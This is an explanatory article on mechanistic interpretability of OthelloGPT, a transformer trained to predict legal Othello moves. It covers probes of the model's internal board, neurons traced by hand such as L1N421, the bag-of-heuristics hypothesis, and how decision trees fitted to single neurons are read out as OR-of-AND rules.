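# Decision-tree summaries of single neurons in game-playing transformers

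## Othello, the transformer trained on it, and its neurons

A decision-tree summary of a neuron uses the answers to a short sequence of yes/no questions about a neural network's input to predict how strongly that neuron, one unit inside the network, responds. Such summaries are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. Their main test case is OthelloGPT, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted small trees to its neurons. In one layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had a tree that accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the neuron's output. Other researchers had already found a few such rules by hand.

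### The game

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

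Here is the middle of the board after black has opened on C5, with white to move. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. (Singh and colleagues count the columns from 0, so their labels run one lower.)

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | empty (legal) | black | empty (legal) |
| **D** | empty | black | black | empty |
| **E** | empty | white | black | empty (legal) |
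| **F** | empty | empty | empty | empty |

White may play C6 because D5, the next square on the diagonal, holds a black disc and E4, the square after it, holds a white one. The move flips D5. White may also play C4, which captures down a column, or E6, which captures along a row. White may not play D6. It also touches black discs, but the line from it through D5 and D4 reaches the empty square D3 before any white disc, and no other direction gives a capture.

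A board pattern is a straight line made up of an empty square, then one or more opposing discs, then one's own disc. For example, C6, D5 and E4 form a board pattern when C6 is empty, D5 holds an opposing disc and E4 holds one's own. A move is legal exactly when at least one board pattern starts on its square, and several may start there at once. Legality can therefore be written as a list of alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of facts about particular squares.

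### The model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built OthelloGPT to test whether a network that learns only from sequences forms an internal representation of the process that produced them. Its input is a list of moves. Its vocabulary has one word for each of the 60 playable squares (the four central squares are occupied from the start), and after every move the model assigns each square a probability of being played next. The input does not specify that there is a board, that C6 touches D5, or that discs flip.

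The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and about 25 million parameters. For each move in the list it holds a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a learned code for that move. Each layer changes the vector by adding to it, twice:

1. Attention reads the vectors of the current and earlier moves and adds what it has gathered.
2. The feed-forward or MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") computes something from the current vector alone and adds the result.

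After layer 7 a linear map turns the vector into scores for the 60 moves.

Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games in which each move was picked uniformly at random from the legal ones. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability, which in the position above is one third each for C4, C6 and E6. The model comes close to this. Its top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% before training, and Singh and colleagues put its legal-move accuracy at over 99%. Memory cannot explain this, because the error rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained a fresh model without the games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible play.

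Another version, trained on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, made an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time. The neuron research uses the model trained on random games. Its predictions have nothing to do with good play, so whatever its neurons compute ought to help it predict legal moves.

### Reading the board from inside the model

Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, here the state of one square, from the model's internal vector. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the vector's 512 numbers. If it succeeds, each state of the square corresponds to a direction in the vector space, which the model's own weights can use just as easily.

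In the first experiments, linear probes used to label each square black, white or empty had an error rate of at least 20% in every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99% accuracy by layer 4 and 99.6% at their best, while linear probes for black and white stayed near 75% on the same model.

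The choice of labels matters this much because the players alternate. The disc on C5 stays black, but it is "theirs" when white is to move and "mine" one turn later. To recover its colour, a probe must combine "mine" or "theirs" with whose turn it is. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. The relative code is also simpler for a model that has to find legal moves, because the same board pattern then makes a move legal for either player.

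A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, so Nanda and colleagues edited the vector. To change a square from "theirs" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square in every layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the edit. They also found that the model linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped.

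Later groups have repeated and extended the central result. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed that the linear code steers the model's moves, and found that its influence depends on the layer and model size. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained eight-layer models on Othello and on games with altered rules, and found that linear probes for mine, theirs and empty worked on these models too.

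Singh and colleagues tested whether the model stores a second copy of the board. They trained linear probes on the vector after layer 5 (99.4% accurate), deleted the directions those probes used, and trained new ones on what remained. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three states. The vector therefore contains no second linear copy of the board, though linear probes could not have detected a non-linear one.

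*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) warns that a probe can read a board accurately even when the model makes little use of it. They trained a model on a version of Othello in which discs never flip. Probes read its board perfectly, but they did equally well on an untrained network, because in that game the square alone determines the colour of its disc. Editing the board the probes found had almost no effect on the trained model's moves. In ordinary Othello such edits do change the model's moves, which is better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses a board.

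### From moves to board to moves

Researchers usually describe OthelloGPT's computation in two stages. In the account that Singh and colleagues adopt, layers 0 to 4 compute the board state, and layers 5 and 6 use it to identify legal moves. Layer 7 seems to clean up the output.

The transformer computes which squares are empty before it computes who owns each disc. Emptiness doesn't depend on flips, because a square is full once anyone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in layer 0 passes this information along. A probe could tell empty squares from full ones 76.8% of the time before that step and 98.9% of the time after it. Ownership takes longer to compute because a disc may change hands many times, and each flip depends on who owned the neighbouring discs at that moment. A person would update the board move by move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot perform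 up to 60 such updates in sequence, so it has to compute the current board from the whole move list in a few steps.

Brodjian and colleagues, who trained a new model of the same design, tested where the first stage ends. They blocked attention to earlier moves from a chosen layer onward and measured the rise in prediction loss, which is normally about 2.03 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The loss rose by 0.013 nats when they blocked layers 6 and 7, by 0.076 when they blocked layer 5 onward, and by more than 0.258 when the block began at layer 4 or earlier. By the end of layer 4, then, the model has gathered nearly all the information it uses from earlier moves. In a second test, they replaced the whole vector with one computed from an edited board, and the predictions followed the edited board only when they replaced it just after layer 3 or layer 4.

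The model builds up evidence about legal moves while it is still computing the board. Nanda and colleagues applied the model's final linear map to the vector at earlier points, to see which moves it would have predicted had it stopped there. After layer 0 the top move was illegal only 21.5% of the time, against 85.6% for an untrained network. The rate fell to 4.9% after layer 4 and to 0.1% at the end. From about move 30 onward, the full set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than a fully correct board does. Few squares are empty late in the game and many of those are legal, so cruder cues may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the model's internal board in late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves.

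### What one neuron computes

Each MLP block contains 2,048 neurons, which makes 16,384 in the model, and their weights account for about two thirds of its parameters. A neuron has a list of 512 input weights, a single number called the bias, and a list of 512 output weights. It works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual stream (after a standard rescaling) by its input weights, adds up the products and adds the bias. Call the result z.
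2. It passes z through a fixed curve, the Gaussian error linear unit or GELU: GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The result is the neuron's activation.
3. It multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds them to the residual stream.

Because the model represents the board state along linear directions, the weighted sum in the first step can act as a tally of facts about squares. Suppose a hypothetical neuron for the diagonal in the example above has a bias of −5, that "C6 is empty", "D5 is theirs" and "E4 is mine" each add 2 to z, and that no other facts affect z.

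| Facts that hold | z | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 0.84 |
| two | −1 | −0.16 |
| one | −3 | −0.004 |
| none | −5 | about 0 |

The neuron responds clearly only when the whole board pattern is present. If its output weights point in the direction that the final map converts into a score for C6, the neuron raises the probability of C6 only in those positions. Singh and colleagues report real neurons that detect when a move becomes legal along a diagonal.

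The table also shows that a neuron's activation need not be zero when its pattern is absent. GELU dips below zero for negative inputs, to about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and returns toward zero only as z becomes strongly negative. A different bias could leave z at 0.5 when the pattern is absent, making the activation 0.35. Training does not push this activation toward zero, since later layers can compensate for a constant offset. Setting a neuron's activation to zero may therefore give it a value it rarely takes, which is a different experiment from removing its pattern from the board.

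### Why a game helps

As Li and colleagues point out, a simple program can compute an Othello board from the list of moves. A claim such as "this neuron is active when C6 is empty, D5 is theirs and E4 is mine" is therefore either true or false in every position of every game. Anyone can run thousands of games, record the neuron's activation, and count how often the rule fails to match it. Descriptions of neurons in a language model are harder to check, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that a neuron might respond to, and a description such as "this neuron detects irony" needs human judgement.

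The right output is also known. For random play, Brodjian and colleagues calculated the lowest loss any predictor could reach, 2.011 nats per move, and their model came within 0.018 nats of it. If disabling some neurons makes the predictions worse, an experimenter can compare the new loss with this exact minimum.

However, a researcher who has exact facts about every position must still choose which ones to put into a rule. Li and colleagues had the correct colour of every disc in every position, but their linear probes failed because the model represented discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. A rule about a neuron can fail in the same way, even if every statement in it can be checked, when the neuron responds to something that the chosen vocabulary cannot express briefly.

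## Neuron rules first found by hand

The idea that single neurons in OthelloGPT follow rules about the board came from work done largely by hand. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the model computes the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board. They traced one neuron in detail for the first stage and compared many neurons with a list of board patterns for the second. The paper is an interim report on work done in a summer training programme led by Neel Nanda.

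### Tracing one neuron

The neuron is L1N421, number 421 in layer 1. Its rule is to shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Like Singh and colleagues, Lin's group number the columns from 0, so column 4 is the fifth from the left. The three squares lie directly below A4. D4 is one of the four central squares, which always hold a disc, so the rule needs no condition on it. "Theirs" is correct whenever A4 captures these discs, because they then belong to the opponent of the player about to move.

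A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes how they found the rule. They started from the sixth move of one game, where the model's representation of C4 changed between two layers. After layer 0, a linear probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability. After layer 1 it correctly read "theirs". They then worked backwards:

1. They split the vector after layer 1 into its parts and measured each part along the probe's "C4 is mine" direction. The MLP block of layer 1 contributed −0.77, attention in that layer 0.19, and everything earlier −0.07. The MLP block had therefore caused the change.
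2. They split the MLP block's contribution among its neurons. A handful had large negative values, and L1N421 accounted for about 37% of the change. Its output weights point away from "mine" for B4, C4 and D4 together.
3. They split the input of L1N421 in the same way. Among the neurons of layer 0, one dominated: L0N260, which is active when the latest move is A4.

About 60% of L1N421's activation came from the code for A4 and from L0N260. The rule therefore explains 20–25% of the change at C4 (60% of 37%). Two more neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30% of the MLP block's contribution and also shift several squares below A4 towards "theirs".

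A second companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, reports that layer 0 seems to have exactly one "move detector" neuron like L0N260 for every playable square.

The first version of the rule had no conditions on B4 and C4. To test it, Lin's group checked the moment when a player chose A4 in each of 50 games. In 44 games both squares were occupied, and L1N421 fired. Both were "theirs" in 37 of these games, and at least one was "mine" in the other seven. In the remaining six games one of the squares was empty, and the neuron did not fire. The group therefore added the condition that both squares are occupied, by either player. The final rule matches the neuron in all 50 games, but this is not an independent test because the group used the same games to choose the conditions.

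They also compared the original position with one from another game, in which B4 was still empty when a player chose A4. The inputs to L1N421, before its bias, were:

| Source of the input | B4 occupied | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the latest move | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Neurons in layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention in layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

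L0N377 is the main reason the neurons' contribution turned negative. It fires when the latest move is A4 and nobody has played B4, and it lowers the input of L1N421. If B4 is already in the move list, three of the eight attention heads in layer 0, which read the earlier moves separately, carry a strong negative signal from B4 to L0N377 and keep it from firing. L1N421 can then fire.

L0N377 is only part of the explanation, however. The direct contribution of attention in layer 0 also fell, by 1.30, compared with 1.70 for the neurons. Lin's group did not interpret the attention contribution or trace how an empty C4 turns off L1N421.

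### Where the rule misfires

The rule is wrong when A4 captures along some other line and the discs below it stay as they were. Here is a made-up position of this kind, from the point of view of the player about to move:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | theirs (latest move) | empty | empty |
| **B** | mine | theirs (just flipped) | empty |
| **C** | mine | mine | theirs |
| **D** | mine | mine | empty |
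| **E** | mine | empty | empty |
| **F** | empty | empty | empty |

A4 is legal because it flips B5 on the diagonal to C6. It captures nothing down the column because the line of discs reaches the empty square F4 before any of the opponent's discs. L1N421 still fires because A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts three squares towards "theirs", although all three are "mine".

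In one of the seven real misfires, both B4 and C4 were "mine". After layer 2, the probe read "theirs" for both squares with probability above 0.8. After layer 3, neither "mine" nor "theirs" reached 0.8, and after layer 4 the probe correctly read "mine". The reading became correct after layer 1 in one of the seven games, after layer 3 in four and after layer 4 in two. All seven corrections came before the layers that identify legal moves.

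Lin's group did not find out which components make the correction. Attention heads are one candidate. In bachelor's thesis work described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar proposed that they copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. This could restore the colour that C4 had before A4. When he simulated the copying over 64,000 games, the simulated and real attention outputs gave the same probe reading for 81.8% of occupied squares. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

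*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes L1N421 as part of a circuit for the flanking rule. In this account, the neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs in the model's representation of the board. This description fits the usual case, but the neuron does not test whether the discs below A4 are flanked. It fired in 44 of the 50 games and was correct for both B4 and C4 in 37 of them. Such a rule can still be useful if later layers can override it.

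### Neurons that match board patterns

In the second stage, Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as a classifier that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They tested whether the neuron was on exactly when the position contained at least one of a chosen group of board patterns. A neuron for C6, for example, might be on whenever a diagonal pattern or a row pattern makes C6 legal. They scored the match with F1, which is high only if the neuron is usually on when one of its patterns is present and rarely on without one.

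Across 60,000 board states, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99. Lin's group called them pattern neurons and counted only those whose patterns all make the same move legal. Without that restriction, a neuron active in every position would count as a perfect detector of some pattern or other, because nearly every position has a legal move.

To measure how much of the game these neurons cover, they counted 1,036 board patterns in Othello, with 15 to 18 for each square. Single-move neurons in layers 4 to 6 classify 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Including all neurons with an F1 score above 0.9 raises the figure to 90.6%.

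The true coverage may be higher. A geometric count gives 1,036 patterns if any of the 64 squares can be the empty one. But in 76 of these the empty square is one of the four central squares, which are never empty in play, so only 960 can occur. If Lin's group divided by 1,036, their neurons cover about 81% of the possible patterns by the strict standard and about 98% by the loose one.

The 610 pattern neurons make up less than 4% of the model's neurons. A single neuron can cover several patterns, so high coverage of patterns does not mean high coverage of neurons.

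An F1 score also cannot show whether the model uses the neuron. Lin's group therefore ablated the pattern neurons, which means overriding a neuron's activation to see what changes in the output. For each neuron they collected games containing any of its patterns, and measured the change in the probability of the move that those patterns make legal (the target) and of all other moves. They found few pattern neurons in layers 0 to 2. The averages for the later layers were:

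| Layers | Change for the target move | Change for each other move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | −1.5% | +0.03% |
| 7 | +15% | not reported |

These figures appear to be percentage points, since a loss of 1.5 points shared among 59 other moves is about 0.03 each. In a position with ten legal moves, the model gives each one about 10%, so ablating one neuron typically removes a modest part of the target move's probability, and other components must supply the rest. Singh and colleagues later ablated all the neurons matching a pattern at once, which is a stronger test.

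In layer 7 the effect reverses. Removing a pattern neuron there greatly raises the probability of the move that its pattern makes legal, so the neuron must have been suppressing that move. This is consistent with the output weights of these neurons, which almost always reduce the move's score.

Lin's group suggest that the model suppresses legal moves because of its random training games, which reward equal probabilities for all legal moves. If pattern neurons in earlier layers each add to a move's score, a move that three patterns make legal could score higher than a move with only one, so something has to level the scores. This would explain the change of sign, but they did not test whether layer 7 suppresses moves with several patterns more strongly.

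The sign of a neuron's effect also matters for reading its rule. Two neurons may fire in exactly the same positions, and so have the same F1 score for the same patterns, while one raises the probability of the move and the other lowers it.

### The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis

Based on these results, Lin's group proposed that OthelloGPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many independent rules that each concern a small part of the board and whose contributions add up. The sum is nearly always right, even though any single rule may be wrong. The alternative is a single algorithm with a short description, such as one procedure that finds flipped discs anywhere on the board.

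L1N421 supports the hypothesis because it makes mistakes that later layers correct, and because its rule does not carry over to other places on the board. Probe readings also support it. The model's representation of a square often switches back and forth between states in layers 0 to 4, as it would if the model were summing many imperfect rules.

Lin's group also applied the final linear map to earlier layers, as Nanda and colleagues had done, and found that illegal squares next to a disc tended to score higher than other illegal squares. They suspect the model uses being next to a disc as a rough cue for legality. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number.

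They present the hypothesis as their best guess and say they cannot rule out that the model learned a single succinct algorithm in addition to these rules. For the first stage, they traced only one rule in detail. They suggest that the model's rare predictions of illegal moves may come from unusual positions where the heuristics work poorly, but they did not check this.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) discusses what the hypothesis would mean for the claim that OthelloGPT has a world model. Mitchell accepts that the model represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. If the hypothesis is right, though, she thinks the representation is neither abstract nor efficient, and she compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets well without a simple underlying model. She adds that the rules could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. That point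 does little to show whether OthelloGPT uses such rules or a more abstract model, because its vocabulary only covers the 8×8 board and it would fail on a larger one whatever algorithm it used. She also notes that, as far as she knows, the report has not been peer reviewed.

In the comments on the report, one reader questioned whether a transformer of this shape could do anything more compact. It cannot update a finished board after each move as a program would, because attention in a given layer can read only what earlier layers have computed. If the board is finished in layer 4, the finished board for the previous move is available only from layer 5 onward, and by then the board for the current move is finished too. The model therefore has to work from partly computed boards, using facts that are probable but not certain.

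The reader made a related point about legal moves. Even a general rule such as "look for this pattern starting from any square" has to run at every square during the same pass. The network would therefore need many copies of the rule, which might take up as much capacity as separate rules for each square. This makes a bag of heuristics less surprising but, as the reader acknowledged, does not prove that no compact solution exists.

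Another commenter compared the network with an ordinary program for checking legal moves. The program may be a few nested loops, but a processor running it carries out a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the test is whether a short description could generate all the rules.

A one-sentence definition of a board pattern is enough to generate the whole list of patterns, and the pattern neurons cover most of that list almost without error. "Heuristic" is a poor name for these neurons because each of their patterns is enough to make the corresponding move legal. L1N421 is a better example of a heuristic because its rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs and applies to only one place on the board.

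The model's size may also matter. Lin's group point out that OthelloGPT seems much too large for its task, which gives it room to memorize many special rules. They propose training transformers of different sizes to see whether smaller ones find more general solutions.

### What the handwork left undone

To find pattern neurons, Lin's group first wrote down a list of board patterns and then looked for neurons that matched them. This method would miss a neuron that responds to something else, such as a disc that has just flipped or an unusual combination of occupied squares, even if it behaved regularly. L1N421 is such a neuron, and the group found it only by tracing a single square in a single game.

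Maar's work shows another risk of choosing the rules in advance. He had seen neurons that seemed to detect particular flips. L1N1411, for instance, appeared to respond when a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 captured discs along the diagonal that ends at C2. He therefore defined a family of rules, each specified by an end square marked "theirs", a direction, and the number of "mine" discs to flip. He assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule held.

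To test the rules, he set all neurons to their average activations except those assigned to rules that held in the position. He then checked whether the model's internal board still recorded the right flips. It recorded them no more accurately than when he set every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where his method left many neurons unchanged.

Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but he warns that he tested only one family of rules and that his code may contain a bug. He may have tested the wrong family or used too loose a threshold for assigning neurons, or the flips may depend on neurons that follow no simple rule. A test of rules chosen in advance cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

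Lin's group planned to automate the search and then rebuild OthelloGPT by hand from the rules it found. Two members of the group, Karvonen and Rager, later worked on the automated study with Singh and colleagues, who describe it as a direct extension of the manual work. The automated study reverses the order of the search, starting from each neuron's activations and using a fitting procedure to select the facts about the board that go into its rule.

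## Fitting a tree to a neuron and reading out its rule

Singh and colleagues build a table for each neuron, in which each row records the neuron's activation at one game position and a list of facts about the board. They then fit a short sequence of yes/no questions about those facts to predict the activation. The data came from 6,000 games of up to 60 moves each, or at most 360,000 positions.

### The facts a tree can use

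Singh and colleagues described every position with 320 yes/no facts:

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State of a square (mine, theirs or empty) | 64 × 3 = 192 | D1 is theirs |
| Latest move | 64 | the latest move was D1 |
| Squares just flipped | 64 | the latest move flipped D1 |

In their numbering, C0 is the third square down the left edge of the board. D1 and E2 continue diagonally from it towards the middle.

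In any position, exactly 64 of the 192 square facts are true, because each square has one state. One latest-move fact is true, and so is at least one flip fact, because every legal move flips at least one disc. Twelve of the 320 facts are always false. Eight of them concern the four central squares, which are never empty and which nobody ever plays on. The other four are the flip facts for the corners, where a disc can never flip because no line of squares continues on both sides of it. A tree cannot use these twelve facts to split positions, because they are false in every position.

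The flip facts overlap with the square facts. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who made the move, so it is normally "theirs" for the player about to move. The flip fact adds that the capture happened on the last move, whereas "D1 is theirs" is true whether the opponent just captured D1 or has held it for twenty moves.

A tree needs latest-move facts to describe neurons like L1N421, whose rule combines a move on A4 with discs on B4 and C4. Square states alone could not express that rule, because A4 is also "theirs" in many positions where the latest move was on another square.

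The list of facts doesn't include the move number. Lin and colleagues found neurons that depend mainly on it, and they saw evidence that these neurons get it from the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each move's place in the sequence. A tree for such a neuron has to rely on indirect signs that it is late in the game, such as a disc in a corner.

The list also leaves out whether a move is legal. If it included "C0 is legal", a tree might predict a neuron well from that one fact without showing which squares the neuron depends on.

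### How the fitting procedure chooses questions

A regression tree is a decision tree that predicts a number, here the neuron's activation. A series of tests sorts each position from the top of the tree down to an end point, or leaf. The tree predicts the same value for every position in a leaf, which is the average activation of the training positions that reached it. This average is the single value that minimizes the total squared error for those training positions.

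scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to trees in a widely used Python library, describes the standard way to build one. Starting with all the positions, the procedure tries each available question, divides the positions into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and computes the variance that remains:

remaining variance = (n_yes / n) × Var(yes) + (n_no / n) × Var(no)

Here n is the number of positions before the split, n_yes and n_no are the sizes of the two groups, and Var is the average squared distance of a group's activations from the group's average. The procedure keeps the question with the lowest result, then repeats the search inside each group.

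Suppose we have 1,000 positions and a made-up neuron. The neuron outputs 2 in the 100 positions where C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, and 0 in the other 900. Its average activation is 0.2, and its variance is 0.1 × (2 − 0.2)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.36.

If D1 is "theirs" in 400 of the positions, all 100 active positions are among them. The other 600 contain only zeros and have no variance. The 400 have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so the split leaves 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Two more questions finish the job:

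| Question | Positions that reach it | "Yes" answers | Average activation in the "yes" group | Variance left over all 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no question yet) | | | | 0.36 |
| Is D1 theirs? | 1,000 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Is E2 mine? | 400 | 200 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Is C0 empty? | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0 |

The finished tree has four leaves. One predicts 2 and the other three predict 0.

The neuron depends equally on all three facts, but the first question removes only 0.06 of the variance while the last removes 0.20. A tree that stopped after two questions would leave more than half the variance unexplained, and it would predict an activation of 1 for 200 positions, although the neuron never outputs 1.

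The example also shows that the order of the questions depends on how common each fact is in the games. For any first question whose answer is "yes" in all 100 active positions, the remaining variance is 0.4 − 40/m, where m is the total number of "yes" answers, so the rarest of the three facts leaves the least variance. If E2 is mine in 500 positions and C0 is empty in 600, asking about them first would leave variances of 0.32 and 0.33, so the procedure starts with D1. The question order doesn't show the order in which the model computes anything, or which square has the largest weight in the neuron.

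### What a one-step search can miss

The procedure picks the best question at each step without considering later ones. Practical programs work this way because finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The resulting tree may be worse than another tree of the same depth.

Exclusive-or is a simple case where this happens. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 when exactly one of two independent facts holds and 0 otherwise, and each fact is true half the time. Its output has mean 1 and variance 1. After a split on either fact, both groups still contain equal numbers of 0s and 2s, so the variance is still 1. Splitting on both facts would predict the neuron perfectly, but because neither split helps by itself, the procedure may pick an irrelevant fact that happens to reduce the variance slightly.

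The labels "mine" and "theirs" are better than "black" and "white" for trees as well as for linear probes, because they reduce an exclusive-or to a single question.

scikit-learn also warns that small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. In Othello, the states of neighbouring squares tend to go together, so two questions may reduce the variance by almost the same amount, and a different sample of games could tip the choice. Two trees for the same neuron can then contain different questions and predict it about equally well. The questions in a tree are therefore one good description of the neuron among several possible ones.

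### Depth and group size

Without limits, the procedure could keep splitting until every leaf held a single position. Such a tree would reproduce the training data exactly but do badly on new games, a failure known as overfitting, and it would be far too large to read. Singh and colleagues set three limits:

- **A depth of at most 4.** This prevents long rules. No path contains more than four questions, and the whole tree has at most 16 leaves.
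- **At least 100 positions before a split.** This prevents the procedure from choosing a question on the evidence of a few positions, where some fact may match the activations by chance.
- **At least 50 positions in each leaf.** This prevents a split that separates off a handful of odd positions. The limit of 100 could not do this alone, because 100 positions might still divide into 99 and 1.

The second limit is redundant because a group must have at least 100 positions to split into two groups of at least 50.

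In practice, the depth limit restricts the tree more than the minimum leaf size does. With 360,000 positions and 16 leaves, the average leaf would contain 22,500 positions, far above the minimum of 50. The minimum matters mainly on paths that combine several rare facts. For example, "the latest move was C0" is true at most once per game, so it holds in no more than 6,000 positions, and two or three further conditions could reduce these to a few dozen.

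A depth limit cuts every branch at the same level, even if one branch would benefit from another question, as Inria's *Importance of decision tree hyperparameters on generalization* demonstrates on a small data set. In the example above, the branch where D1 is not "theirs" ends after a single question, but its three spare levels can't extend a different branch. Inria's tutorial lists settings that let branches differ more in length, including a cap on the total number of leaves. Such a cap would allow one long path beside several short ones, which might suit a neuron that detects one long board pattern, but some rules would then contain many more conditions. A depth limit of 4 keeps every condition list short, but a board pattern of five or more squares cannot fit on one path in full.

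### The on-or-off version

Singh and colleagues also fitted binary trees, which predict only whether a neuron is on. They counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded 10% of its maximum. Each leaf predicts whichever state is more common among the training positions that reach it, and the F1 score measures how well these predictions match the neuron's actual state.

The search for questions works as before, but with a different measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is the Gini impurity, which equals 2p(1 − p) if a share p of the group is on. This is twice the variance of a list of 0s and 1s with the same share of 1s, which is p(1 − p), so minimizing either one gives the same questions. A binary tree built with the Gini impurity is therefore a regression tree for a neuron whose activations have been rounded to 0 or 1.

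Rounding removes variation that may be of no interest, such as the small negative values that GELU produces when a pattern is absent. It also removes the difference between weak and strong responses, which may matter. A neuron with a maximum of 3 counts as on at both 0.35 and 3, so a binary tree is not scored on whether it can tell the two apart.

The fixed fraction can also put the boundary in the wrong place. For example, a neuron might have a weighted sum z of 2.5 when all three facts of its pattern hold and 0.5 when only two do. GELU turns these into activations of 2.48 and 0.35. If 2.48 is the neuron's maximum, the cut-off is 0.248, and the neuron counts as on in both cases. Its binary tree would then describe positions where at least two facts hold, while the regression tree would also show that the neuron responds about seven times as strongly when all three do.

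### From leaves to a rule

Singh and colleagues turn the regression tree's numerical predictions into a rule for when the neuron is on by sorting the leaves into "on" and "off" with Otsu's method, which was developed in image processing to separate foreground from background. The method tries every possible cut-off, measures the variance within the groups below and above it, weights each variance by the group's size, and picks the cut-off with the lowest total. The tree minimizes the same quantity when it chooses a question, but it groups the activations by the answer to a question about the board, while Otsu's method groups them only by how large they are.

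A second made-up neuron shows the whole read-out. It outputs 2 when C0 is legal because of the diagonal pattern from before, or because of a pattern along the row (C0 is empty, C1 is theirs, C2 is mine). Suppose that fitting a depth-4 tree to 1,000 positions gives these leaves:

| Answers on the path | Positions | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| C0 not empty | 500 | 0 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine | 80 | 2 |
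| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not mine, C1 theirs | 50 | 0.6 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not mine, C1 not theirs | 70 | 0 |
| C0 empty, D1 not theirs, C1 theirs, C2 mine | 40 | 2 |
| C0 empty, D1 not theirs, C1 theirs, C2 not mine | 80 | 0 |
| C0 empty, D1 not theirs, C1 not theirs | 180 | 0 |

The leaf with an average of 0.6 contains two groups of positions. C2 is mine in 15 of the leaf's 50 positions, which completes the row pattern and makes the neuron output 2. The neuron outputs 0 in the other 35. A question about C2 would separate the two groups, but it would be the fifth question on that path.

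Otsu's method can split the leaf averages at two points. With each leaf weighted by its number of positions, the variance within the groups is 0.069 for a cut between 0 and 0.6, and 0.017 for a cut between 0.6 and 2. The second cut gives the lower variance, so the mixed leaf counts as off and only the two leaves with an average of 2 count as on.

The rule then follows in two steps:

1. Join the answers on the path to each "on" leaf with AND.
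2. Join the resulting conditions with OR.

For this neuron the result is:

(C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine) OR (C0 is empty AND D1 is not theirs AND C1 is theirs AND C2 is mine)

This OR of ANDs is called disjunctive normal form. It suits Othello because the rule for legal moves has the same form, as do the groups of patterns that Lin and colleagues matched to neurons by hand.

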